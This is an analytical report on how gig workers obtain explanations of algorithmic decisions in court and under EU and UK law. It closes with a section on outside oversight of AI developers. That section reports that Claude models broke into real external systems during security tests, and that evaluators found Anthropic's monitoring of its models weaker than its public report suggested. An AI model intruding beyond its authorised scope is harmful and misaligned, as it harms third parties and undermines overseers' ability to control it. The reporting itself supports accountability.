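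The unions could take the first step without seeing the software. *L'algoritmo Franck, cieco ma non troppo* (Fassina, 2021) reports that riders had worked out how the system operated by watching it and comparing notes with their delegates. Fassina heads CGIL's legal office and has an interest in crediting the riders, but the court record supports much of this account. Deliveroo's website also described the two figures, and the company's witness confirmed that missing a booked session lowered a rider's reliability.

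Deliveroo told the court that late cancellations had no effect on a rider's statistics. But it warned riders on its website that cancelling less than 24 hours ahead could lower them, and Prisco testified that cancelling late had cut his reliability from 86% to 81% and moved him from the second group to the third. Deliveroo could have settled the question by producing the formula, but it never explained how it calculated the scores. The court held that the burden of proof was on Deliveroo because the company had the evidence, and found that late cancellations could harm a rider's ranking.

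The shifted burden of proof thus largely made up for the lack of disclosure. The unions could have used the formula to calculate exactly how much striking disadvantaged each rider, but they could win without it because the court held Deliveroo's silence against the company.

Deliveroo's witness also revealed that the company corrected a rider's statistics in two situations, when an accident had kept the rider from consecutive shifts and when the site had crashed. It used a special program to simulate the missing attendance. Riders could hardly have learned this from their own data. Deliveroo had argued that its system neither had nor sought information about why riders missed sessions. The court concluded that treating strikes and illness like any other absence was a "conscious choice", since the company could make exceptions when it wanted to.

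The court ordered Deliveroo to pay the unions €50,000 and to publish the order on its website and an extract in the newspaper *La Repubblica*. Deliveroo had already dropped the ranking, perhaps because of the lawsuit or the data protection authority's investigation, so the court could not order an end to it.

No rider received compensation for lost hours. The unions sued in their own right and did not have to name anyone the ranking had harmed. This protected riders from retaliation but left their individual losses out of the case. The ruling also came from summary proceedings, in which the court examines the evidence less fully than at a trial.

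### Manjang and the changing explanation

Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier, began delivering for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire in November 2019. The app regularly asked him for a selfie to verify that he was the person using the account. According to the Employment Tribunals' *Mr P E Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd Others* (2022), a preliminary judgment in his case, Uber emailed him on the evening of 30 April 2021 to say that it had permanently suspended him for sharing his account. Shortly before midnight, he received a message that he had failed a facial recognition check. He replied that the algorithm seemed to be racist and asked for a person to compare the photos. Uber upheld its decision the next day, citing "continued mismatches".

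Manjang sued for indirect race discrimination, harassment and victimisation (punishing someone for complaining about discrimination). He relied on research showing that facial recognition makes more mistakes with people from ethnic minorities.

In November 2021, Uber gave a different explanation. It said that Manjang had gone through 43 identity checks in under eight months, choosing a computer check for 36 and passing them all. He had chosen human reviewers for the other seven and failed once, in December 2020, when they rejected a dark selfie that Uber later accepted was probably of him. Uber said it had closed the account because the times and locations of four login attempts on 28 and 29 April suggested that more than one person was using it. Abdifatah Abdalla had lost his Uber account over a similar signal.

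Uber said human error had caused the incorrect messages. It had restored Manjang's access on 16 September 2021 without telling him. It then asked the tribunal to dismiss the claim, arguing that he had blamed a computer check he had never failed.

Manjang's case shows how opacity can weaken a discrimination claim. Under British law, he had to identify a practice, show that it put people of his race at a disadvantage, and link it to what had happened to him. Research on facial recognition would not help if a human reviewer had rejected the photo or if Uber had closed the account because of an unusual login. Manjang did not know which rule Uber had applied to him, whereas the riders in Bologna knew that missing a session lowered their ranking and could show how that rule affected strikers.

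In July 2022, Employment Judge Frazer refused to dismiss the claim. Both sides accepted that Uber had not given Manjang the correct reasons at the time. Uber had produced a log of his photo checks, but no document about the unusual logins. The judge called the log "only one piece of the puzzle" and could not decide the claims fairly without full disclosure. The judge also let Manjang add an alternative claim that the human checks disadvantaged Black couriers, because Manjang had learned of their role only from Uber's defence.

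Manjang's lawyers had already asked for the pass rates of both kinds of check, the reviewers' training and ethnic background, and the reasons for closing and reopening the account. Uber answered in part and said it had no duty to disclose anything at that stage. A tribunal can order a company to hand over internal policies and other documents that an access request would not cover, but this can take a long time. A judge did not set a timetable for disclosure until March 2023, with copies due that September, according to a later Employment Tribunals ruling, *Mr P A Edrissa Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd Others* (2023). A 17-day final hearing was to begin in November 2024. Uber had meanwhile appealed against the refusal to dismiss the claim, then asked Judge Frazer to reconsider it, with little success.

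Few couriers could pay for a case like this. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), Britain's equality regulator, and the drivers' union ADCU funded it, according to the EHRC's *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog*. The parties settled for an undisclosed sum in March 2024. BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case* reports that Manjang still worked for Uber Eats at the time. He did not regain his account through the settlement, because Uber had restored it before he filed the claim.

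Moss (2024), in *Uber Eats settles driver’s facial recognition discrimination claim*, attributes Manjang's suspension to "ethnically-biased facial recognition technology". Nobody proved this, because the settlement meant that no tribunal would test whether the software was biased (BCLP, *UK HR Two Minute Monthly*, 2024). Uber may have settled because its case was weak, or because a 17-day hearing would have been expensive and embarrassing even if it had won. Manjang received money, but the settlement gave other couriers no finding they could use.

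### The BOSCO software and Spain's electricity discount

The BOSCO case concerned electricity bills rather than work. The Spanish government provides electricity companies with a program called BOSCO to check who qualifies for the *bono social*, a discount for vulnerable households. Civio, a Spanish group that campaigns for open government, built an online tool to help people find out whether they were eligible. It then heard from people whom the companies had refused even though they seemed to qualify.

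In 2018, Civio requested BOSCO's technical specification, test results and source code under Spain's freedom of information law. The national transparency council ordered the ministry to release the first two but let it withhold the code. Civio compared the specification and test results with the rules for the discount and found that the program could refuse eligible people, including some who received widow's pensions.

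A description of the system was therefore enough to expose the errors, because the law set out who should get the discount. If the law grants the discount to everyone below a certain income, and under the specification the program rejects some of them because of their type of pension, a reader can find the mistake without seeing any code. But a reader cannot tell from a specification whether the programmers followed it, so Civio went to court for the code as well.

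Civio lost in December 2021 and again in April 2024. The government argued that releasing the code would infringe its intellectual property and endanger public security, since attackers could look for weaknesses. On 11 September 2025, the Supreme Court ruled for Civio, holding that these interests did not justify withholding the code of a program that helps decide whether people receive a social benefit. The security concern is reasonable, but outside experts can also find weaknesses before attackers do if they can read the code.

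The refused applicants gained much less. The case was about Civio's right to information, so the Supreme Court did not order the government to reassess anyone's application or pay missed discounts. The government does not appear to have reopened past refusals as a group. A household could use Civio's findings to apply again or complain, but only if it heard about them. With a 25% discount, a household paying €60 a month would save €180 a year, which is too little to justify hiring a lawyer. A fault that harms many people slightly is unlikely to reach court unless an organisation brings a case.

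### How employment status limits remedies

A self-employed driver has the same rights under the GDPR as an employee. But the right to a minimum wage, paid holidays or protection from unfair dismissal often depends on how the law classifies the person, so a driver can have excellent evidence of low pay and still have no right to higher pay.

FNV, a Dutch union federation, tried to solve this problem for Uber drivers by arguing that they were employees and that the taxi sector's collective agreement applied to them. A lower court agreed. In 2025, the Dutch Supreme Court clarified that no single factor takes precedence in deciding who is an employee and that courts must give full weight to signs of entrepreneurship. On 27 January 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that the drivers concerned did not have employment contracts, according to Eurofound's *Uber ruling* (2026). They had invested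 in their own cars, chose their hours, could refuse trips and bore financial risks. Many drivers also worked through several platforms.

The Court of Appeal added that other Uber drivers might still be employees if their circumstances differed. Individual drivers can therefore still try to win employee status, but it is much harder for a union to win it for all of them together. Someone who leases a car and drives only for Uber might succeed where a colleague who owns a car and uses three apps would fail. FNV was more successful against Deliveroo, whose riders the Dutch Supreme Court had recognised as employees.

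Drivers' data can help either side in such disputes. When James Farrar sued Uber in Britain over his employment status, Uber used its records to show that he had refused 60% of the trips it offered him in one 91-hour week, and argued that this made him more like a small business. Farrar won, and later founded Worker Info Exchange because the experience had convinced him that drivers needed control of their own data.

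Discrimination law can sometimes avoid the question of employment status. The Bologna court did not have to decide whether the riders were employees, because Italy's equality rules also cover self-employed people. Purificato reports that six weeks later, a court in Florence rejected another union case against Deliveroo because of how the court classified the riders. That case relied on a law against anti-union conduct, so the unions' choice of law mattered a great deal. In Britain, the tribunal still had to decide Manjang's status when he settled, so he could have lost on that point without any ruling on the identity checks.

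### Dubal's criticism of transparency rights

Veena Dubal, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, thinks transparency rights are a poor way to protect workers. She makes two main arguments in *Data Laws at Work* (2025).

First, these rights treat workers like consumers. A consumer who learns how a shop uses their data can go elsewhere, but a worker depends on the job for income, and the law gives the employer authority over how they do it. Telling workers about a pay system and treating their continued work as consent therefore does little to protect them. Dubal argues that workers care more about secure jobs, predictable wages and dignity than about information, and that few have the money, expertise or power to enforce a right to it.

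Her second argument is that software creates harms that existing employment law does not prohibit. A traditional employer tells workers the rules and judges each person by them. An algorithm may compare workers with one another and keep changing what it rewards, so someone can work as hard on Tuesday as on Monday but earn less. Dubal calls one version of this "algorithmic wage discrimination", where a company uses data about workers to pay them differently for similar work. This can be legal as long as everyone earns at least the minimum wage and the differences do not disadvantage a protected group. An explanation would tell workers what the company is doing but would not give them a way to stop it.

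Dubal's main evidence is the litigation against Uber and Ola. Ola eventually listed factors it used to allocate work, including cancellation history, distance from the customer and the fraud probability score. It did not say how much each counted, and it introduced the list with "such as", so drivers could not tell what it had left out. Farrar told Dubal that when drivers do understand the logic, "then the rule changes". Dubal wants lawmakers to ban harmful practices directly, such as using automated systems to set wages or dismiss people.

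She sees some use in disclosure. She reports that Worker Info Exchange's requests have helped some individuals get their jobs back. Evidence that software closely controls their work can also help drivers prove that they deserve employment rights, and unions can use it in campaigns.

### Disclosure as evidence for unions and courts

Greville and Gauci (2026) give these benefits more weight. In *The Role(s) Played by Trade Unions in Strategic Litigation*, they argue that unions can overcome much of the imbalance between a worker and a platform because they can collect evidence from many people, pay for long cases, and sue without exposing one worker to retaliation. On this view, a worker can pass the information to an organisation that can use it in negotiations or in court, rather than having to understand an algorithm or confront the company alone.

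Greville and Gauci's examples show that unions can do this, but not how often they succeed. The examples include defeats, such as a British union's failure to win the right to bargain with Deliveroo. Many of the cases concern employment status, where unions may rely more on contracts and testimony than on data obtained through transparency rights.

The Bologna case partly contradicts Dubal. Deliveroo's ranking was relational in her sense, because a rider's place depended on how everyone else had scored. An older law still applied to it, but only because the ranking penalised strikers. A rider who dropped to the third group because of a flat tyre, or because she studied on Saturday evenings, would probably have had no claim. The court expressly did not rule on whether the booking system as a whole was lawful, and objected to Deliveroo's refusal to consider protected reasons for absence. Deliveroo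 could have kept the ranking if it had made exceptions for those absences.

The case also gives only limited support to the reply. The unions used information that riders had gathered collectively, but it came from observation, Deliveroo's website and witnesses. There is no indication in the court record that access requests played an important part. If equality law had left the full burden of proof on the unions, they would have needed much more information from inside the company.

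Manjang's case fits the reply better, because he needed to know what had happened before he could frame his claim properly. It also supports Dubal's concern about power, since he obtained Uber's second explanation only after he had sued, and could continue only because a regulator and a union paid. The BOSCO case shows that disclosure can work well for finding errors, but under conditions that gig workers often lack. Civio could compare the program with the legal rules on who should receive the discount, whereas no law sets what Uber should pay for a trip across London, beyond general rules such as the minimum wage.

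Dubal's criticism is therefore strongest for variable pay and job allocation, where a full explanation may reveal nothing illegal. In the 2026 collective claim against Uber, the claimants try to avoid this problem by challenging the automation itself under the GDPR. The criticism is weaker where a company breaks an existing rule and workers lack only the evidence to prove it.

Direct bans would not remove the need for disclosure either. If a law forbade software to set wages, a company could claim that managers set them, as Uber did with deactivations, and someone would have to check whether that was true. Australia lets some platform workers challenge an unfair deactivation directly, and Greville and Gauci report that one Uber driver, with a union's support, won the pay he had lost while his account was closed. Such a law gives drivers the remedy that the GDPR lacks, but a tribunal still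 needs to know why the company closed the account before it can decide whether that was fair.

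## What newer laws add and take away

The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) creates new duties to explain automated decisions and bans some of them. It applies to companies that organise people's work through an app or website, and it addresses several of the problems that the Amsterdam drivers met under the GDPR. But because a directive binds governments, a driver can generally use it against a private company only once their country has written it into national law. Most countries missed the 2 December 2026 deadline for doing so.

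### What a blocked driver would receive

Suppose a platform blocks a driver's account on 1 March. Under the GDPR, the driver can make an access request and may wait until June for the data. Under Article 11 of the directive, the platform must give written reasons by the day the block takes effect, even if the driver doesn't ask for them. It must also name a contact person the driver can discuss the facts with.

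If the driver asks for a review on 3 March, the platform must give a precise and substantiated written reply by 17 March. If the decision infringed the driver's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks or, if it cannot, offer compensation. It must also take steps to avoid repeating the mistake, which can include changing the software.

Article 22(3) GDPR requires none of this. Under the directive, Uber would have had to give the Amsterdam drivers reasons on the first day. Two of them were still waiting for reasons three years after suing.

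But the duty to correct covers only decisions that infringe the driver's rights, and the directive mostly leaves those rights to contracts and national employment law. A driver whom the platform mistakes for a fraudster probably has a good claim, but one it removes because their rating fell to 4.49 may have none if the contract clearly allows this. The platform also judges first whether it was wrong, so a driver who disagrees still needs a court or a regulator.

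Data protection authorities will enforce the rules on software, with fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. The same authorities took more than six years to decide the French drivers' complaint about deactivation. Drivers are better protected against retaliation, because a platform that ends someone's work after they assert these rights may have to prove that it had another reason.

### Does a human decision make the review real?

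Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account. This would rule out the temporary blocks that Uber's software imposed by itself.

Platforms reasonably object that if a thief takes over a driver's account at three in the morning, software can block it within seconds, while an employee may need an hour. But automatic blocks also hit many people who have done nothing wrong. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026), by two Human Rights Watch researchers, cites their organisation's survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and platforms later cleared nearly half of those workers. The figures are self-reported, and some workers may have blamed an algorithm for an employee's decision. A platform could address both concerns by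 keeping staff on duty at night.

The directive does not specify how closely the human must look at the case, so an employee who approves 200 closures an hour could still meet the requirement for a human decision. The people who oversee the software must have the training and authority to overrule it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. A court would still have to examine what they did, as the Court of Appeal did with Uber's team in Kraków.

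Whether a decision was fully automated matters less than under the GDPR, because the right to an explanation covers decisions that software merely supported. The third Amsterdam driver, whom Uber interviewed, could also have received an explanation. Drivers would no longer have to prove full automation before finding out how the software contributed to a decision.

Vague explanations may be harder to prevent. A platform could give "irregular trip activity" as its reason. Its duty to substantiate its reply to a review request should help, and national courts could adopt the standard from Dun & Bradstreet, which requires a company to explain how it actually used the person's data.

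### Information about the system, and who pays for an expert

Article 9 requires platforms to describe their systems to workers in writing by the first working day, before certain changes and whenever a worker asks. The description must include the main parameters, their relative importance, and how a worker's data or behaviour influences the result. Uber's 2025 transparency report, which lists factors without weights, would not meet this requirement. Workers' representatives receive a fuller account before the platform introduces or changes a system, which partly addresses Farrar's complaint that the rule changes once drivers understand it.

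At least every two years, platforms must also evaluate how decisions made with their systems affect people, including whether workers are treated equally. Workers' representatives take part and receive the results. Until now, drivers have had to pool their data to learn anything similar. Because the platform conducts the evaluation, a union may want to compare it with the drivers' own data.

Just Eat's unions in Spain said they could not assess an algorithm. Article 13 of the EU Platform Work Directive lets representatives of employed platform workers choose an expert when they need one to examine a system. If the platform has more than 250 workers in the country, it must pay the expert's costs, as long as they are proportionate.

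Social Europe's *Platform work directive delivering rights for all* welcomes the directive's extension of collective rights to people who are genuinely self-employed. Their representatives can obtain information about the systems and ask for a review of a decision, but Article 15 does not give them the right to a paid expert. A platform with 5,000 self-employed drivers could therefore have to provide a detailed description of its software without having to pay for an expert to help them understand it.

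The directive may turn some of those drivers into employees. It presumes that workers are employees when the facts show that the platform directs and controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise. National law still determines what counts as control. FNV's defeat in January 2026 suggests that Dutch drivers who own their cars and use several apps could remain self-employed.

Countries must also ensure that people hired through an intermediary, such as couriers who work for a contractor, have the same protection as those who deal with the platform directly. In Spain, a good national law would let couriers in Uber Eats' contractor fleets get an explanation of the algorithm from Uber Eats itself.

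Dubal's criticism of variable pay still applies, because the directive still lets platforms use software to set fares and assign trips. It does bar some of the data that the software could use, including data on workers' emotional or psychological state (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). Platforms also may not collect personal data while someone is neither working nor offering to work. Glovo's app collected such data in Italy.

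### Four countries met the deadline

According to Haász, only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia adopted the necessary laws in time. About ten other countries had finished consulting employers and unions or had published work plans. Malta and Cyprus already had rules on the employment status of platform workers, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the directive. Simet and Bacciarelli, writing the day before the deadline, listed the same countries as Haász except Lithuania. They found that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

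On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", as The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports. The Commission can take late countries to the Court of Justice, which can fine them. In 2025, the Court fined Germany €34 million for its delay in implementing a directive on whistleblowers. Such fines put pressure on governments, but a driver in Berlin who loses an account in the meantime still has to rely mainly on the GDPR.

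*Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that unions also fear some governments will use the new laws to weaken existing ones. The directive does not allow governments to cite its adoption as a reason for lowering protection, though they could give a different reason.

### Spain is still consulting

Spain adopted its Rider Law five years before the directive's deadline but was late in transposing the directive itself. In August 2026, the Labour Ministry was holding a prior public consultation, according to a law firm's note, *Public consultation on the transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (Garcia, 2026). In such a consultation, the government asks whether a law is needed, what it should achieve and what it should contain. There is no sign that the government had sent parliament a bill by December.

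The planned law would cover platform workers in general, whereas the Rider Law's presumption of employment covers only couriers. It would also strengthen the rules on transparency and human oversight. Part of the delay may be because the government wants to reconcile the directive with a new International Labour Organization treaty on platform work, Convention No. 193, and with existing data protection and AI law.

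The main gain for platform workers would be individual rights. A courier would be entitled to written reasons and a review even at a company without a works council. The directive would not help the contact-centre staff whose union sued over days off, because their employer is not a platform.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

People outside platform work may gain more from the EU's AI Act. Article 86 lets a person ask for an explanation if four conditions are met:

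- an organisation made a decision about them using the output of an AI system
- the Act lists that use of AI as high-risk, excluding critical infrastructure
- the decision has legal effects or affects the person to a similarly significant degree
- the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The list of high-risk uses includes hiring, dismissal, monitoring workers, assigning tasks based on behaviour, and most credit scoring. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if an employee made the final choice. A bank could not avoid this duty by having someone click "refuse".

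Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation. Someone with a good claim under the GDPR or the Platform Work Directive would use that instead. Article 86 matters most for people like a job applicant whom a recruiter rejected after software ranked her low, because the Court of Appeal's reading of the GDPR would have left her without an explanation.

But Article 86 sets no deadline for answering and creates no right to a review. "Main elements" could also mean much less than the recorded values that would have let Anna, the invented loan applicant, find the false entry in her file. The Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover programs that only carry out rules written by people. Spain's BOSCO program and the fraud rules in Uber's ERAF software might therefore fall outside it, even though both can do as much harm as a system that learns from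 data.

It is unclear when people can rely on Article 86. The Act originally set the date at 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed on amendments, the AI Omnibus, that change the timetable, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. The Commission had proposed postponing the main rules on high-risk uses such as worker management until 2 December 2027 at the latest. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those rules, which suggests that it applied on schedule. But those rules include the article that defines high-risk systems, and a company could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until that definition applies. A worker who invokes Article 86 before December 2027 should therefore expect a dispute.

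### The Digital Omnibus and access requests

While these laws add rights, the Digital Omnibus would narrow some of those in the GDPR. The Commission proposed this package of amendments to the EU's digital laws in November 2025. The package is meant to cut compliance costs without lowering protection, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a REGULATION OF THE EUROPEAN PARLIAMENT AND OF THE COUNCIL* (2026), a June draft of national governments' negotiating position.

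The Commission wanted to let companies refuse an access request, or charge for it, when people use the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". Its proposal would also have lowered the burden of proving that a request is excessive, and would have treated "overly broad and undifferentiated requests" as excessive.

Companies can make a fair case for some limit. Answering a request for everything can take days, and a person in a lawsuit may send one mainly to put pressure on the other side. But the proposal would have seriously disadvantaged workers. A platform could have argued that drivers who check their pay or challenge a dismissal have a purpose other than data protection. Drivers also have to ask for everything when they do not know which scores exist.

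The June draft appears to drop most of this. A company would have to show that the person intended abuse, such as provoking a breach to claim compensation. The CJEU had already decided something close to this in March 2026, in the case of the newsletter subscriber. But the draft's examples of abuse seem to include requests intended "to adversely affect a judicial procedure". A platform facing hundreds of claims might accuse a driver of this for requesting evidence for a tribunal, even though the driver is not trying to damage the procedure.

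The draft would also let a data protection authority refuse complaints that are abusive in the same sense. It would excuse some small businesses from notifying customers of things they already know. Platforms could hardly use this exception, because it excludes companies that process a lot of data and does not apply in employment. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, had objected to the Commission's original version because people who receive less information find it harder to use their other rights.

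### The Digital Omnibus and automated decisions

The Commission also wanted to rewrite Article 22. EDRi describes the change as a move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Companies would still need a contract, a law or the person's consent to justify an automated decision, but they could rely on a contract even where a human could have made the decision.

Supporters say that companies need this certainty, since a human could in theory make almost any decision. Under the current wording, a regulator could conclude that automation was never necessary. For drivers, the change could affect the main argument in the 2026 collective claim against Uber. Uber could defend automated pricing as necessary for its contracts, and the foundation would find it harder to reply that a person or a simpler method could set the fares. The change would be less useful to platforms that deactivate people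 automatically, because the Platform Work Directive separately forbids that.

National governments moved away from the rewrite in their first compromise text. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that this text appeared to leave the structure of Article 22 unchanged. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* welcomed this but warned that other risks remained. The European Parliament could still bring the rewrite back.

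The two sides also disagree about whether the Commission prepared enough. A study by the European Trade Union Institute concludes that the proposal weakens workers' data protection rights, and the Commission published it without a comprehensive impact assessment (Turki, *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO*, 2026). The human rights organisation that brought the French drivers' complaint co-signed an appeal not to sacrifice people's rights for simplification (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026). The Irish government, which chaired the Council's negotiations, expects lower costs and more innovation (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

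None of these changes is law yet. Governments had planned to agree their position in June 2026, but Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, as AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports. The governments reached agreement on 21 October, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Rudl expects Parliament to settle its own position in February. Parliament has many amendments to consider, and the privacy group noyb analysed more than 1,000 on data protection and online privacy for its *Ranking* (2026). Parliament must then negotiate a final text with the governments, so the EU will miss its leaders' target of finishing by the end of 2026.

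### The UK now allows more automated decisions

The UK has already gone further than the Commission's proposal. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. A company no longer needs a contract, a specific law or explicit consent before it lets software make a significant decision about someone. It can usually rely on its own legitimate interests, provided the person's interests do not outweigh them. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data.

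In return, the company must give the person information about the decision and let them state their view, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Suppose software rejects a British job applicant without anyone reading the application. Under the old rules, the applicant could argue that the employer should never have decided this way. Now the employer can often do so lawfully if it tells the applicant about the decision and offers a proper review. The new rules suit people who notice a bad decision and have time to object, but the old prohibition also protected people who did not notice or object.

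The Act usefully makes explicit that a decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in it, so a company cannot escape the safeguards with a purely symbolic review. A minister can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, which could make the test clearer or weaker.

A British company answering an access request need only make a "reasonable and proportionate" search. Courts and the regulator had largely taken this view already, but a platform can now cite the statute when it leaves out old location logs. People can also complain directly to the company, which must acknowledge the complaint within 30 days. The company may not resolve the complaint, however, so a driver may still have to go to the regulator.

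British drivers may be able to avoid some of these changes by suing Uber's Dutch company under the EU's version of the GDPR, as others have done in Amsterdam, but British workers whose employers operate only in the UK don't have that option.

### Which failures each law would repair

The entries for the directive assume that a country has adopted it in full.

| Failure | Platform Work Directive | AI Act, Article 86 | Digital Omnibus proposal | UK Act of 2025 |
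|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswered requests | Reasons due without a request when an account is blocked; two weeks to answer a request for review | No deadline | Commission: more grounds to refuse. June draft: company must show abusive intention | Company must acknowledge a complaint within 30 days, but need only make a proportionate search |
| Symbolic review | A human must decide on blocks and closures; explanation due even if software only supported the decision | Explanation due even if a human decided | Commission: automated decisions easier to justify. Governments' first draft: dropped this change | Human involvement must be meaningful, but companies may automate more decisions |
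| Vague explanations | Main parameters and their relative importance; substantiated reply after a review | Role of the system and main elements of the decision | No improvement | Information about the decision, with little detail specified |
| No expert help | Platform pays if it has more than 250 workers in the country, but only for employees' representatives | None | None | None |
| No remedy | Correction or compensation if the decision infringed the worker's rights | None of its own | None | Right to contest, but no duty to reverse a wrong decision |

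## What the record implies for outside oversight of AI

Companies that build advanced AI models hold most of the evidence about what those models do and write most of the published accounts of it. An outsider who wants to know whether a model is dangerous is in a similar position to a driver who wants to know what triggered a fraud signal.

The five kinds of disclosure apply to these companies with some adjustment. The nearest equivalent of a driver's own data is a raw record, such as a transcript of what a model did during a test. A company can also give its reasons for a single decision, such as releasing a model. It can describe how it trains and monitors its models, publish results from many tests, or let outsiders inspect the models and records directly.

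### Four ways to check an AI company

| Arrangement | What outsiders receive | What they can check | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published system cards and risk reports | The company's own description, results and reasoning | Whether the argument holds together, and whether released models behave as described | Nothing happens, unless a law requires publication |
| Contracted evaluators | Confidential documents, sometimes also internal data and interviews | Whether the confidential evidence supports the public claims | They can say so publicly or stop work |
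| Regulators with compulsory powers | Whatever documents and access the law lets them demand | Whether the company has met its legal duties | They can impose a fine |
| Vetted researchers under the Digital Services Act | Data held by very large online platforms and search engines | Risks that appear across many users | A regulator can order access and fine the company |

Many developers publish a system card with each new model, covering its abilities, test results and safeguards. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also publishes reports that make a case about how much risk its models pose. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides part of the argument into numbered claims, such as that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Readers can look for gaps in the reasoning but have to trust the company about the evidence.

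Such reports can still be revealing. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a failure that Anthropic disclosed in the August report. For eleven months, its bioweapon filters did not run on conversations with contractors hired by outside vendors to give feedback on its models. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logging of suspicious messages. Anthropic later had one of its models search the raw transcripts. The model flagged 1,197 as high risk, all but 62 of them from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate safety testing. Outsiders would probably never have learned of the failure if Anthropic had not disclosed it.

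Contracted evaluators see more, under terms they agree with the company. METR, a Californian non-profit that tests advanced AI models, has done much of this work. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose AI models without the developer's agreement, either itself or through independent experts. It can also demand documents and access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

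Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers apply for data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. An AI company comes under it only if the Commission designates one of its services. Researchers apply to a national regulator and must show that they are independent of commercial interests, can keep the data secure and will publish their results. The company may object that access would endanger security or trade secrets, but it must then propose an alternative, and the regulator decides. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, which Article 40 also protects.

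This design avoids a weakness of the audits that pooled drivers' data. Binns and colleagues had to rely on 258 Uber drivers who volunteered, but a vetted researcher could ask for a random sample of all users.

### What METR saw, and how it changed METR's view

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend. The three METR researchers relied solely on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to Anthropic's feedback.

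METR's best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July 2026, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Limited capability will stop keeping the risk low as models improve. METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

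The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. These examples led METR to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal likewise went beyond Uber's general description of its risk team and asked about particular cases.

But METR was still reading Anthropic's own account. The company had selected the examples, so METR could not use them to calculate how often the monitoring failed. Everyone else knows that the examples changed METR's view but cannot judge whether that change was justified.

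METR then received much more access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time employees. To find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research, they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

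This time the public saw less of the evidence behind the conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was able to say so, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR's deeper access made its judgement better informed but left outsiders more dependent on that judgement.

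Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording hid how close the company was to a factor of two, though it was not false. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as its assessment, METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

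### Do outsiders need the raw records?

Having to give records to outsiders can lead an organisation to discover a mistake before the outsiders read them. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents, found by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company noticed in August, while assembling material for METR, that its search had missed a set of transcripts. These contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity.

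A summary can hide an error even in a small set of answers. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR thought the survey was weak evidence anyway, partly because the sample was too small. METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

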